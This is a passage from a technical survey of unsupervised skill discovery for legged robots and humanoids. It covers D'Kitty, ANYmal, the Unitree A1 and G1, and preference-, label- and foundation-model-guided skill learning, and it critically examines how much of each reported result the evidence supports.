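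At every step, the agent observed 43 numbers: the body's position and orientation (6), the angle and speed of each joint (24), the last action (12) and how upright the robot was (1). The skill code was two numbers between −1 and 1. The algorithm drew a code at random and kept it fixed for an episode of up to 200 steps, or 20 seconds.

Sharma and colleagues tested the four versions on a simulated D'Kitty. The long buffer eventually gave a higher reward, but the robot learned much faster with the short one, so they chose the short buffer, with α set to 10, for the real robot. They did not transfer any skills from the simulation. The real robot's training began with a random policy, as Sharma notes in his article for Google.

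Judging by its settings, off-DADS reused its data heavily. After roughly every 200 to 600 new steps, it trained the policy on 128 samples of 256 recorded steps each, so it used each step about 50 to 160 times on average. The original DADS used each step about eight times in the simulated comparison.

### From standing up to walking in chosen directions

The robots collected about 300,000 steps over three days, with 20 hours of effective training time, including maintenance. At 10 steps per second, that is just over 8 hours of movement, so for more than half of the 20 hours neither robot was gathering experience.

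Within the first hour, D'Kitty learned to stay upright. Falling ended the episode and any further reward, so the agent had a reason to avoid it even though the reward had no term for balance. For the next few hours, its movements depended little on the skill code, and the intrinsic reward stayed low.

A regular gait appeared after five or six hours. At first, the robot walked in more or less random directions, but the reward began to rise. Over the following hours, the code began to determine the direction, and the reward rose quickly. The robot developed two distinct gaits and used them for different directions. Sharma and colleagues report that by about 16 hours it could reliably walk in several directions and was still adding new ones.

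The learning curve on the real robot closely followed the one from simulation, which suggests simulation was a good guide for choosing the settings. However, Sharma and colleagues describe only one training run on hardware, so we don't know how often another run with different random starting weights would produce an equally useful repertoire.

The cables also restrained the robot slightly, and Sharma and colleagues think this encouraged it to develop several gaits and to prefer simple, reliable movements. If they are right, part of the repertoire was an adaptation to the cables, and the robot might behave differently without them.

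### What people supplied

The researchers wrote no reward for walking, but they made it the obvious way to earn the intrinsic reward by giving the skill dynamics model only the robot's x and y coordinates, as in the main Ant experiments. Posing on the spot would have earned almost nothing. Atanassov and colleagues consider this kind of restriction a strong bias towards a particular task. Sharma and colleagues see it as a benefit because it lets a user decide which aspects of behaviour the agent should vary.

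Both views seem right. Someone who plans to use a robot for navigation has good reason to specify that position matters. But the experiment then provides little evidence about whether useful skills would emerge if the designers had not known what the robot was for.

The same restriction worked for a different kind of task, tested only in simulation. Sharma and colleagues trained D'Claw, a three-fingered robot hand, to turn a valve. Its skill dynamics model received only the valve's angle as input, so moving the fingers without turning the valve earned no reward. The hand learned to rotate the valve in both directions, and a planner used these skills to turn it from random starting angles to random targets.

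People also decided which movements were unacceptable. An episode ended if D'Kitty tilted more than about 25 degrees, which ruled out skills that depended on rolling or lying down. The designers limited the motors to about half their maximum drive signal after finding that the motors then didn't need replacing. The designers still had to tighten screws that came loose during random exploration.

#### Getting the robot back to its starting position

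After each fall, the robot had to be upright again before training could resume. Sharma and colleagues tried a programmed recovery routine, but it was slow and did not work from every position. They also tried a detector that resumed training as soon as the robot was upright and otherwise waited for a person to help. This was faster, because D'Kitty is small enough to pick up, but someone had to watch. The detector sometimes started an episode too early, so they wrote a filter for the faulty records.

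Once the robot could walk, it also had to return from the edges of its enclosure, where the cameras tracked it less accurately. This problem grew as the skills improved. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025), Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues still needed people to bring their robot back when it left the training area. Cui and colleagues (2026) instead transferred skills from simulation to a physical robot.

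#### Running out of room

The two robots in the enclosure became more likely to collide as they learned to move. About two-fifths of the way through training, Sharma and colleagues continued with only one robot. Halfway through, they enlarged the area as far as they could and recalibrated the cameras.

Even this was not enough, so Sharma and colleagues shortened the episodes from 200 steps to 100, then to 80 and finally to 60. At the average speed the robot reached by the end, a 200-step episode would have covered more than 4 metres, the full width of the original enclosure. But the short episodes began to harm learning at around 300,000 steps, and they stopped there.

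Training ended for lack of space while the reward was still rising. The researchers expected more training to produce more skills, as it had in simulation. This is plausible, but the experiment tested an unfinished repertoire. It also gives no measure of coverage on the real robot, such as the range of directions or speeds. The evidence for variety consists of pictures and videos of different gaits and orientations.

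### Testing single skills

Sharma and colleagues tested the finished skills in 20 trials. In each trial, they ran a randomly drawn skill code for 100 steps, or 10 seconds. The robot travelled 2.17 ± 0.59 metres and fell before the end in 5% of trials.

The distance is good evidence that most codes made the robot walk, which is an achievement for a machine that had started with random movements. However, the variation of 0.59 metres doesn't measure how repeatable the skills were. The robot might always cover 1.6 metres with one code and 2.8 with another, in which case an operator could rely on both, or it might cover 1.6 metres on one attempt and 2.8 on the next with the same code. Running each code several times would distinguish these cases. Sharma and colleagues had done this with the simulated Ant in 2019, but they reported no such test for D'Kitty.

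The 5% fall rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single fall in 20 trials. The exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 25%. A robot that fell in a quarter of trials would still have a 2.4% chance of falling at most once in 20.

This uncertainty matters a lot on longer walks. The table shows the chance of walking for one minute without falling, if we treat the minute as six independent periods of 10 seconds:

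| True chance of a fall in 10 seconds | Chance of a minute without a fall |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% |
| 5% | 74% |
| 25% | 18% |

An operator could depend on the first robot for most purposes but could hardly use the last one without someone standing by. We can't tell from the 20 trials which we have. The trials also held a single code throughout, so they didn't test a planner's switches from one skill to another.

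### Steering towards a goal

To test navigation, Sharma and colleagues placed a box with LED markers in the tracked area, and the planner chose skill codes that would bring the robot closer to the box. The planner worked as it had with the Ant, and the robot received no training on reaching goals.

The published trajectories show D'Kitty moving towards the box, so the planner could choose suitable skills and use them in sequence on a physical robot. Tests of single skills could not have shown this, because the robot had not deliberately practised switching between skills. If the planner held each code for 10 steps, as in the Ant experiment on the same kind of task, it made a new choice every second. The robot's two gaits make switching harder, since a change of direction could require a change of gait in the middle of a stride.

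Sharma and colleagues present trajectories and videos of the navigation test, but they don't report how many times they tried, how often the robot reached the box, how long it took or how close it got. The appendices contain derivations, training settings and the simulated hand, with no further navigation results for D'Kitty.

Videos can prove that something is possible, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens, especially if the researchers chose which ones to show. Even a perfect record leaves the success rate uncertain if there were few attempts. If the robot had reached its goal in five out of five attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would extend down to 48%. With 20 out of 20, it would extend down to 83%.

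Suitable measures for the navigation test already existed. In their 2019 simulations, Sharma and colleagues had calculated the average distance to the goal over a fixed set of test goals. ROBEL includes a task in which D'Kitty must walk to a target while facing a given direction. It measures the percentage of runs that succeed and how often the robot exceeds its limits on joint position, speed and electric current. Reporting these figures for the planner would have made the navigation result far more informative.

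We also don't know how accurate the robot's skill dynamics model was. Because the planner kept updating its plan, the robot didn't need a very good model to reach a nearby box. A longer route that required planning several skills ahead would be a harder test of the model.

### Beyond the enclosure

Training on the real robot was an advantage for planning because the skill dynamics model learned from the same legs, floor and cables that the robot used later, which avoided any mismatch between simulated and real physics. But the model learned only about that setting, so a carpet or a slope could change the movement each code produces. Sharma and colleagues did not test either.

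The skills may also work differently in other places, because the robot's observations included its position in the enclosure, which the 2019 experiments had generally withheld from the policy. A policy that receives its position as input may learn to respond to the same code differently in different parts of the room, as METRA's policy later did in simulation. The pull of the cables also varied with position, which might have encouraged this on the real robot. Testing the robot from unfamiliar starting points would show whether each code still produced the same behavior.

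The system worked only within view of the cameras, which measured the robot's position and orientation and located the goal. To send D'Kitty down a corridor without them, an operator would need another way to get this information, probably with larger errors and delays.

The reported tests did not include obstacles either. In principle, the planner could steer around a table if someone entered its location. But the model represents the robot as a point and does not predict where the legs will be, so the planner would need a safety margin to keep a foot from catching on the table.

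Excluding unwanted behaviour is harder still. The two-number code has infinitely many possible values, so an operator would have to find whole regions to avoid rather than cross bad codes off a list. The tilt rule and the motor limit made harmful movements less likely during training, but neither lets the operator forbid a particular skill afterwards. A planner that scores only the distance to a goal wouldn't avoid an unstable gait either, unless the predicted path showed that falling would stop the robot from getting closer.

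## Robot experiments since 2024

The D'Kitty experiments showed that a planner could use learned skills to walk a real robot towards a box, but not how reliably. Researchers have since tested skill repertoires on larger robots, including a humanoid. Most train the policy in simulation and then copy it to the robot. This avoids the repairs and lack of space that limited the D'Kitty experiments, but the policy must then work despite differences between the simulator and the real robot.

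Three studies put a whole repertoire on hardware. Atanassov and colleagues used ANYmal, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, and Grillotti and colleagues used the smaller Unitree A1. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, used the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. They differ in what people supplied and in how much of the real robot's performance they measured:

| Study | Where it trained | What people supplied | How an operator directs the robot | Results on the real robot |
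|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atanassov and colleagues | Simulation | Nine rewards for safe, smooth movement | Calculates a code from a target position | Two targets reached, shown in a plot |
| Grillotti and colleagues | Real robot | A reward for walking forward and a definition of safe posture | Tries skills and keeps the best | Scores for five kinds of damage, from two runs |
| Li and colleagues | Simulation | 2.4 hours of human motion and six penalties | Calculates a code from a reward, a pose or a motion | Errors for six motions, with most other abilities only shown |

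### Skills with a chosen speed on ANYmal

LSD and METRA reward a skill for moving as far as possible in the direction of its code vector. When Atanassov and colleagues used each method to train a simulated ANYmal legged robot in 2024, this reward made nearly all the skills fast, even those with short vectors. An operator could choose where the robot went but couldn't make it slow down.

Their solution is a norm-matching objective, which requires the movement to match the length of the code as well as its direction. Training minimises the error

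e = ‖N(φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)) − z‖²

where N is the number of steps in an episode and φ is the network that turns a state into a short list of numbers. As in LSD, φ can't change by more than the state does. The policy's reward is 1/(1 + σe), where σ is a constant, so it is highest when e is zero.

Suppose an episode has 300 steps, the code is (30, 0) and σ is 0.01. The ideal change in φ is then 0.1 per step:

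| Change in φ per step | LSD reward | Norm-matching reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.10 | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.15 | 4.5 | 0.31 |

LSD always gives more reward for moving faster, while norm matching penalises moving too fast as much as moving too slowly. The skills learned with norm matching were spread much more evenly from slow to fast.

The objective doesn't strictly guarantee slow skills. The limit stops φ from changing more than the state does, but the state can change more than φ, so the robot could sprint while φ changed slowly. Atanassov and colleagues acknowledge this but say it caused no trouble in practice, because the nine additional rewards biased the robot towards standing still over moving vigorously.

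The rewards in Atanassov and colleagues' experiments cover collisions, energy use, abrupt actions, body height and similar factors, but none specifies where the robot should go. Without these rewards or a rule for ending an episode, the simulated robot fell over and rolled around. Adding only a rule that ended the episode when its body touched the ground was enough for it to learn to walk in many directions. Atanassov and colleagues conclude that the rewards aren't crucial for discovering varied skills, but that a real robot needs them.

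#### Reaching a position

As with METRA, an operator sends the robot to a goal by calculating the code φ(g) − φ(s), where s is the current state. Here the goal g is s with only the position changed, and the code is not scaled to length 1. The system recalculates the code at every step, so the code gets shorter as the robot approaches the target, and the robot slows down. With a fixed code, the robot would walk through the target and keep going. In simulation, robots trained with the older methods repeatedly overshot the target, and one trained with METRA eventually fell over.

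The real ANYmal walked to two targets in succession, and a plot of its position shows it stopping at each. Atanassov and colleagues describe this as accurate but don't report the average error or the number of attempts. Even if we count the targets as two independent successes, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends down to 16%.

One improvement on D'Kitty's test is that ANYmal didn't need cameras around the room, because the manufacturer's software estimated its position relative to its starting point. Errors in such estimates usually accumulate, so a longer route would be a harder test.

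The code for this experiment had two numbers, which φ used for horizontal movement. With three numbers, a simulated robot could also turn to face a chosen direction on arrival. Longer codes were harder to train, partly because a walking robot can't vary its tilt much without falling.

### Learning on the A1 and adapting to damage

Grillotti and colleagues trained their robot on a real floor, as the D'Kitty researchers had. Their method, URSA, needed five hours of data. At 20 actions per second, that is at most 360,000 steps, roughly as many as D'Kitty took. URSA learns a world model and trains the policy on imagined sequences of 15 steps, which makes better use of each real step.

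URSA uses an external reward. In the damage experiments, the robot was rewarded mainly for moving forward while staying upright. URSA is designed to learn many ways of doing this instead of only the best one.

It defines a skill as the average of certain features of the robot's movement. If the features record which feet are touching the ground, for example, the code (0.8, 0.3, 0.8, 0.3) specifies a gait, possibly a limp, in which the left feet are down 80% of the time and the right feet 30%. The policy must maximise the reward while keeping its average features close to the code. For the damage experiments, a network learned two features by compressing the joint angles and the height of the body.

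During training, URSA keeps a collection of 4,096 feature values that the robot has reached and draws new codes from near them. Once the collection is full, URSA removes the value closest to its neighbour each time it adds a new one, so the collection spreads out over what the robot can do. For example, if the limit were four values and the collection contained 0, 1, 1.1 and 3, URSA would add 5 when the robot reached it and drop either 1 or 1.1.

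The collection only includes values from safe states, and a separate constraint penalises the policy for leaving them. This is a form of exclusion, but people have to define "safe" before training, and here it meant that the robot was roughly upright.

#### Choosing a skill after an injury

Grillotti and colleagues then disabled single joints or whole legs and had the robot search its repertoire for a skill that still worked. The search starts with predictions of how well each of 512 skills would perform on an undamaged robot. The robot tries a promising skill, measures the reward, updates its predictions for similar skills and tries again. After eight trials, it keeps the best skill.

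Grillotti and colleagues compared URSA with DayDreamer, which learns a single way of walking, and DOMiNiC, which learns eight that must each earn at least 90% as much reward as the best. They report that URSA beat all baselines in 5 of 9 simulated damage scenarios and 3 of 5 on the real robot. In simulation, URSA did best when an upper leg joint failed, while DOMiNiC's few strong gaits did better when whole legs failed. On the real robot, URSA beat DayDreamer except when the back right leg was damaged.

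Unlike the ANYmal test, this one provides measurements, but they come from only two runs per scenario. The number of wins is also weak evidence by itself, because in five scenarios without a tie, one of two methods always wins at least three, even if they are equally good. URSA's performance generally fell less under damage, which is more encouraging.

The experiment tests selection by trial and error. The operator doesn't need to know what any skill does, but the robot needs a reward it can measure and must survive eight attempts. Success also depends on which features were chosen earlier. Grillotti and colleagues warn that leaving the rear leg joints out of the features would probably produce less varied rear leg movements, and so worse results when a rear leg breaks. Designers would therefore have to anticipate the damage to some extent.

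Another version replaced the learned features with forward speed and turning speed, so an operator could set both directly. The robot followed slow commands better than fast ones, especially when moving forward. The researchers suspect that the robot could reach some of the requested speeds for a moment but not sustain them. A repertoire built from momentary states can therefore contain codes for behaviours that the robot can't maintain.

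### Diversity as a training aid

Skill discovery can also help a robot learn one demanding task. In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion*, Rho, Garg and colleagues (2025) combine a reward for overcoming obstacles with a reward for diverse skills. The algorithm learns the parameter that balances the two. Their simulated four-legged robots learned to crawl, climb, leap and jump off vertical walls, and a real robot leapt across a gap.

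In experiments by Rho and colleagues, a diversity reward pushes the robot to try different movements until one gets it past an obstacle. They show that this can replace much of the manual reward design. But we can't tell from this success whether an operator could direct the other skills the robot tried.

### Human motion as a guide

A humanoid is much harder to train without a task than a four-legged robot, because nearly all random actions make it fall. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) note in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* that forward-backward representations trained on poor data tend to collapse to a few policies that are of little use for any task.

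The FB-CPR method also trains on recordings of people from AMASS, a large motion capture dataset that records the positions of people's bodies over time. The recordings contain no labels such as "walking" and no motor commands, so the agent still has to work out how to produce each movement.

FB-CPR uses the recordings in four steps:

1. It turns each recorded motion into a skill code by averaging B(s), the backward function, over the states in the motion.
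2. A discriminator receives a state and a code and estimates the probability, D, that the pair came from a recording and not from the agent.
3. The agent receives a reward of ln(D/(1 − D)). If D is 0.8, the reward is 1.39, and if D is 0.2, it is −1.39. When the discriminator can't tell, D is 0.5 and the reward is zero.
4. The policy maximises F(s, a, z) · z, the usual forward-backward value, plus a constant times the expected future reward from the discriminator.

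This policy gets more reward when the discriminator misclassifies its movements as a person's, whereas DIAYN's policy gets more reward when its discriminator correctly identifies the skill being used.

The discriminator needs both the code and the state as input. Otherwise, the agent could get a high reward for moving in a generally humanlike way, even if no single code reproduced any of the recorded motions. When the discriminator receives the code too, the agent gets little reward for dancing if the code belongs to a recording of someone walking.

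The recordings guide the agent, but it isn't limited to copying them. FB-CPR also trains on random codes and on codes for single states that the agent has reached. For these codes, the policy has to balance the reward implied by the code against the reward for human-like movement.

Tirinzoni and colleagues trained a model called Meta Motivo to control a simulated human body with 23 movable parts. An operator can give it a motion to follow, a pose to reach or a reward to maximise, with no further training. They report that in simulation it was competitive with methods trained for particular tasks and better than other unsupervised methods.

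### From a simulated body to a real humanoid

Li and colleagues adapted FB-CPR to the Unitree G1 in November 2025. They believe their model, BFM-Zero, is the first of its kind to let an operator give a real humanoid several kinds of instruction without retraining. Its code has 256 numbers. Training used 1,024 simulated robots in parallel for about 192 million steps, or 44 days of movement at 50 steps per second.

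A real robot can't measure everything that is available in simulation, so BFM-Zero's policy receives only the joint angles and speeds, the body's rotation speed, the direction of gravity, and a history of the last four steps. The robot doesn't need the networks that evaluate the policy during training, so those networks can also receive the rest of the simulated state, such as the body's height and velocity.

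Li and colleagues also vary the simulated physics during training, a technique called domain randomisation. They change the mass of each body part by up to 5%, vary the friction, shift the centre of mass by up to 2 centimetres, add noise to the sensors, and push the robot. A policy that works under all these conditions is more likely to work on a real robot, which won't match any of them exactly.

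#### What "unsupervised" means here

BFM-Zero learns without a reward for any particular task, but people guide its training heavily. It uses motion recordings from LAFAN1, a set of 40 motions lasting several minutes each, which Li and colleagues adapted to the G1's body. A discriminator rewards human-like movement, as in FB-CPR. About 30% of training episodes start with the robot in a falling position, so it practises recovering.

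Six penalties also discourage movements that could damage or destabilise the robot. They apply to joints near their limits, abrupt changes of action, contact between body parts, tilted feet, rolled ankles and slipping feet. The policy maximises the sum of three values: F · z for the operator's code, one for human-like movement, and one for avoiding the penalties.

The operator's instruction therefore competes with two other objectives that have the same weights for every code. This helps exclude dangerous movements, but an operator who later wants to forbid something else must either retrain the agent or include the penalty in the requested reward.

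Removing the penalties hardly affected performance in simulation, and some scores rose slightly. On the real robot, removing them caused severe instability, because the robot made large movements that the simulator models poorly and placed its feet less precisely. This is a strong reason not to infer real-world control from simulated scores alone, including most benchmark results for skill discovery.

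#### The cost of realistic training

To measure what these adaptations cost, Li and colleagues trained an idealised version whose policy saw the full state and whose simulated physics never changed. The table compares it with the version they put on the robot, with each tested under the conditions it was trained for:

| Test in simulation | Idealised version | Version for the robot | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
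| Following a motion (error) | 1.07 | 1.10 | 2.47% |
| Maximising a reward (score out of 500) | 299.3 | 221.9 | 25.86% |
| Reaching a pose (error) | 1.03 | 1.14 | 10.65% |

Performance at following a motion barely dropped, while scores on reward tasks fell by about a quarter. The drop in reward scores is a problem for steering because a reward lets an operator ask for something that nobody has recorded. Li and colleagues point out that many of their rewards are zero unless the robot gets the behaviour almost exactly right, so a small error can lower the score a lot.

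#### When a reward produces a bad code

Another likely reason is how the code is calculated. BFM-Zero averages across 400,000 states drawn at random from its training experience, so a second draw gives a slightly different code. If only one state in 10,000 earned any reward, the code would depend on about 40 states, and an unlucky draw could change it noticeably.

Li and colleagues got fairly consistent results when they repeated the calculation for a command to move at 0.3 metres per second, but a few of the attempts for a command to stand still scored very poorly. They suspect that domain randomisation makes the recorded states more varied and a small sample less reliable. An operator could guard against such failures by calculating several codes and testing them in a simulator, but would lose some of the convenience of instant instructions.

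The results also depended on which records the codes were calculated from. The human recordings worked better for walking forwards, backwards and sideways, while the robot's own training experience worked better for turning on the spot, crouching and walking with a low body, movements that the recordings cover less well.

An experiment with codes of different lengths helps to distinguish behaviours a model never learned from those it learned but the formula failed to select. The average reward score rose from 214 with codes of 32 numbers to 307 with 512, then fell to 252 with 1,024. But when Li and colleagues searched for better codes by trial and error, the largest model matched or beat the smaller ones they compared it with on the tasks where it had struggled. It could already perform those behaviours, but the formula had not found the right codes.

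#### Combining commands

The code is an average of B(s)r(s), so adding two rewards adds their codes, apart from any rescaling. An operator can therefore combine "walk backwards" with "raise your arms" by adding the rewards. Li and colleagues tested eight such combinations in simulation and showed some, including this one, on the real robot.

Adding the rewards for two commands can make a robot perform two skills at once, which planners that choose one skill after another don't provide. But it doesn't guarantee that the robot will do both. If walking backwards and raising its arms are each worth 1 point per step, the robot still earns 1 of the 2 points by walking backwards with its arms lowered, and it may do only that if raising them makes it less stable.

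They also found that different random samples for the same arm-raising reward led the robot to raise its arms in different ways. They present this as useful diversity, but an operator who wants repeatable behaviour would have to save a code that works instead of recalculating it each time.

### What the real G1 did

Li and colleagues say the hardware tests were meant to confirm the model's abilities qualitatively on a few selected tasks. A single model followed walking, dancing, fighting and sports motions, moved between poses, and responded to rewards for speed, arm height and body height. People kicked the robot, pushed it and pulled it to the ground. It got up and returned to the requested pose, although the code given to the model described only that pose.

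These demonstrations are impressive, especially the recoveries, because the operator didn't have to select a separate skill for getting up. But Li and colleagues don't report how many pushes the robot survived or how often it carried out a reward command.

They do report tracking errors for six motions. Their measure is the length of the list of 29 joint errors, averaged over time. Dividing it by √29 gives a typical error per joint, which the table shows in degrees. The simulated figures include domain randomisation:

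| Motion | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| First dance | 8.2° | 12.7° |
| Second dance | 9.8° | 10.6° |
| Slow walk | 7.0° | 9.2° |
| Fast walk | 8.4° | 13.7° |
| Walk with turns | 8.0° | 12.3° |
| March | 9.8° | 14.9° |

The average is about 12 degrees on the real robot and 9 in simulation. Li and colleagues report a difference of 0.0117 radians per joint, or 0.7 degrees, but they appear to have divided by 29 instead of √29, which makes the gap look about five times too small. An extra 3.6 degrees per joint is still modest for a dance, and part of it may come from the robot's random starting pose. It could matter more for a task that requires placing a hand or foot precisely.

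#### Carrying a 4 kg load

In the clearest test of steering under changed conditions, the robot had to stand on one leg with a 4-kilogram weight attached to its torso. With the code calculated from the target pose, it lost its balance and hit something in its surroundings within 5 seconds.

Li and colleagues then searched for a better code without changing the policy's weights. The search sampled codes around the original one, scored them, and sampled again around the best. A code received a point for each step in which the right foot was more than 15 centimetres off the ground without unintended contact. With the new code, the robot kept its balance for more than 15 seconds.

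The repertoire therefore contained a way to balance with the load, even though the original code didn't produce it. But this is only one example, and the search relied on a simulator. An operator would have to know about the load, model it, and write a suitable reward before the robot could adapt.

### Adapting to unseen dynamics

Ideally, a robot would detect such changes from its own movements. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) explain why an ordinary forward-backward representation can't do this. If its training data come from several environments that look the same to the agent, it learns the average of their futures.

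Suppose an agent has to leave a room whose door is to the north in half of the training data and to the south in the other half. The values of its actions might be:

| Action | Door to the north | Door to the south | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go north | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Go south | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Use a slow exit to the east | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An agent that relies on the averages always chooses the slow exit, which is never the best option. Bobrin and colleagues found this kind of interference in a grid world with movable doors. Training on either layout alone produced codes that mostly gave the same correct action, while training on a mixture produced codes that gave conflicting actions.

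Belief-FB trains a second network to summarise a short, reward-free sequence of movements as a vector h that describes the environment. The forward function F receives h as well as the state, action and code, so it can predict a different future for each environment. A further version, Rotation-FB, draws the training codes from around h, which gives different environments separate regions of the code space.

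Both versions were tested in a simulated four-room building, on a moving point mass, and on a simulated ant in wind. In the first two settings, the agents trained on 30 variations and were tested on 20 new ones. The new methods earned up to twice as much reward as the alternatives.

Averaging of this kind might explain part of BFM-Zero's performance loss on reward tasks, since domain randomisation also mixes many physical conditions. BFM-Zero's history of recent steps gives it some information about the current conditions, but Li and colleagues didn't test whether that is enough to tell different conditions apart.

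Belief-FB doesn't solve the problem of the 4-kilogram load either. Bobrin and colleagues assume that the training data cover the situations the agent will face, and their agent needs a short sample of exploratory movement in the new environment before it can choose well. A point mass can explore freely, but a humanoid with an unfamiliar load might fall before collecting the sample.

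## Studies in which people guide which skills are learned and used

The planners and formulas that direct a skill repertoire need a reward or a target state. Many people who might want to direct a robot can't provide either, but they can usually recognise behaviour they like or dislike. Their feedback changes what the repertoire contains if they give it while the skills are being learned, but afterwards it only helps them find behaviour the repertoire already contains.

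### Comparing pairs of behaviours

Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, guide skill learning with preferences between pairs of behaviours. Their method, HaSD, has four steps:

1. The agent practises with LSD's reward alone, which favours moving far in the direction of the skill code, until its behaviour is varied enough to be worth comparing.
2. A person looks at two short segments of behaviour and picks the better one.
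3. A network learns to score every step so that the preferred segments get higher totals.
4. The policy trains on LSD's reward plus α times the learned score, where α sets the strength of the guidance. The person then compares more segments as new skills appear.

The third step uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of relating scores to choices. If the two segments have total scores R₁ and R₂, the model predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

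exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With totals of 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the person picks the first segment is 73%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual choice, which is 0.31 if the person picks the first segment and 1.31 if they pick the second. An unexpected choice therefore changes the scores more.

In the main test, a point moved around a circular room with four hazardous areas. A script preferred segments that went far from the start while avoiding the hazards. Hussonnois and colleagues then froze the skills and trained a controller to reach random goals. The controller received a reward only for reaching the goal and no information about the hazards:

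| Skills | Goals reached | Average cost from hazards |
|---|---|---|
| LSD, without guidance | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| SMERL with preferences | 68.9% | 3.9 |

HaSD cut the cost by 44% with almost no loss of control. SMERL, which learns to satisfy the preferences first and then diversifies, was safer but covered less of the room, so its controller missed many goals. HaSD's remaining cost may come from how the controller used the skills. The skills were trained from the centre of the room, but the controller started anywhere and could switch skills at every step.

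Preferences can also add skills that an intrinsic objective would miss. In a simulated room with a box, the script labelled segments as preferred when the box travelled further in them. HaSD's skills moved the box to more places than LSD's with all five robots tested.

In most of these experiments, the researchers used as many comparisons as they needed. With only 40, HaSD's skills were about as poorly aligned with the preferences as LSD's. The researchers also made 1,400 comparisons themselves in an hour and trained a reward model on them to stand in for a person. The results were similar to those from the script, though noisier.

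### Naming behaviours

Comparisons work less well when a person wants several kinds of behaviour. Someone may want a robot that can both run and do backflips, and asking which is better reveals little about either. In April 2026, the same three researchers therefore replaced comparisons with category labels in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*. A person looks at one segment and either assigns it to a category, such as running, or marks it as irrelevant.

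A network learns to predict these labels. Part of the skill code specifies a category, and the policy's reward includes the logarithm of the probability that the network gives that category. If the code specifies running, this part of the reward is −0.22 when the network gives running a probability of 80%, and −2.30 when it gives 10%. The policy also receives rewards for exploring and for making its skills distinguishable. The weight of the category reward grows as labels accumulate.

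This category reward resembles DIAYN's, except that a person decides what the categories mean. This also makes skills easier to select, because an operator can set the category to running and vary the rest of the code to get different ways of running.

The researchers compared skills learned from labels with skills learned from preferences in a two-dimensional room where the wanted behaviours were trips to particular sectors. HaSD's skills covered the sectors noticeably less well once there were four or more. The skills learned from labels covered them more evenly, even with 16.

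The method also did well on four simulated robots, using 1,400 labels from a script. However, its advantage over HaSD was not statistically clear in the tests with frozen skills. The categories were the same as the test tasks, and the script computed the labels from the tasks' own rewards. The guided agents therefore had help that would not exist for a task nobody anticipated during training.

Much of a person's effort can be wasted if the agent rarely does anything relevant. When the algorithm chose segments to label at random, only 2% of the labels for Hopper, a one-legged robot, marked a wanted behaviour. Choosing segments that the network predicted to be relevant raised the share above half for every robot.

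The researchers tried labelling by hand in the two-dimensional room with four categories. Each segment appeared as a single picture of the agent's path, so they could judge it at a glance, and they gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes. The resulting skills closely matched those from scripted labels.

### Judgements from foundation models and videos

*Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* presented FoG in October 2025, a method in which a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, does the judging instead of a person. FoG requires no labelled segments, but a person still has to describe what they want.

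If the agent has exact measurements of its state, the researchers describe the task and the measurements to ChatGPT or Claude and ask for a short scoring program. One such program, meant to stop a simulated two-legged runner from flipping over, gives a score of 0 when the body is tilted more than 90 degrees and 1 otherwise.

If the agent receives only images, FoG uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches text. CLIP compares the image with two descriptions, "agent stands normally" and "agent flips over". The score is 1 if the first description fits better and 0 if the second does.

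FoG multiplies METRA's reward by this score, f:

r = f(s′) × (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

A movement worth 0.8 is still worth 0.8 if the robot ends up upright, but nothing if it ends up on its back.

In three runs on the image-based runner, METRA's skills made the runner flip in more than 70% of episodes. FoG's skills made it flip the least of all the methods that learned to move around, and they covered a similar range of positions to METRA's. An agent trained with the foundation model's score as its entire reward learned only static poses, because the scores were too noisy to pursue directly. The scores worked much better as a filter on the intrinsic reward.

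FoG can also guide agents towards behaviours that are hard to define with a formula. In one test, it guided a simulated humanoid towards "twisted" postures, and ten people compared the result with a humanoid trained by METRA. They chose FoG's humanoid as more twisted 90% of the time. In a similar test for running postures, they chose FoG's humanoid 70% of the time.

However, multiplying the reward by zero is weaker than a penalty. Under METRA's reward, moving back and forth earns nothing overall. With FoG, an agent that moves forward upright and returns upside down keeps the reward for the way out and loses none of it on the way back. The low rate of flipping suggests that this wasn't a serious problem for the runner, but it could be where unwanted states are easier to enter and leave.

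FoG also scores each state separately, so it may miss problems that only appear over time. The paper acknowledges this and notes that generated scores are not guaranteed to be appropriate.

People can also guide an agent with videos. In *Do's and Don'ts* (2024), a network learns to distinguish videos of wanted and unwanted behaviour, and its output determines how much reward a skill can earn by moving. The FoG paper later tested this method on the image-based runner, and the robot flipped over in more than 35% of episodes. The network had learned to judge states partly by the colour of the ground instead of the robot's posture. The videos also came from the agent's own environment, and *Do's and Don'ts* acknowledges that such footage isn't readily available in practice.

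### Guidance from 40 labels

A network that learns to judge behaviour from a few dozen labels can easily overfit them. *COLLIE*, published in June 2026, avoids this by calculating its guidance directly from the labels. The paper calls this guidance "training-free" because there is no extra network to train, but the agent still has to learn its skills under that guidance.

A labeller marks segments of 20 steps as good, neutral or bad. For any other state, COLLIE finds the nearest labelled state of each kind, measured by distance in φ, and calculates a weight:

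w = (e^(−n) + 2e^(−g)) / (e^(−b) + e^(−n) + e^(−g))

Here b, n and g are the distances to the nearest bad, neutral and good states. The weight is 0.2 when these distances are 1, 3 and 4, and 1.8 when they are 4, 3 and 1. COLLIE multiplies METRA's reward by this weight, so in this example the agent gets about nine times as much reward for moving around near good states as near bad ones.

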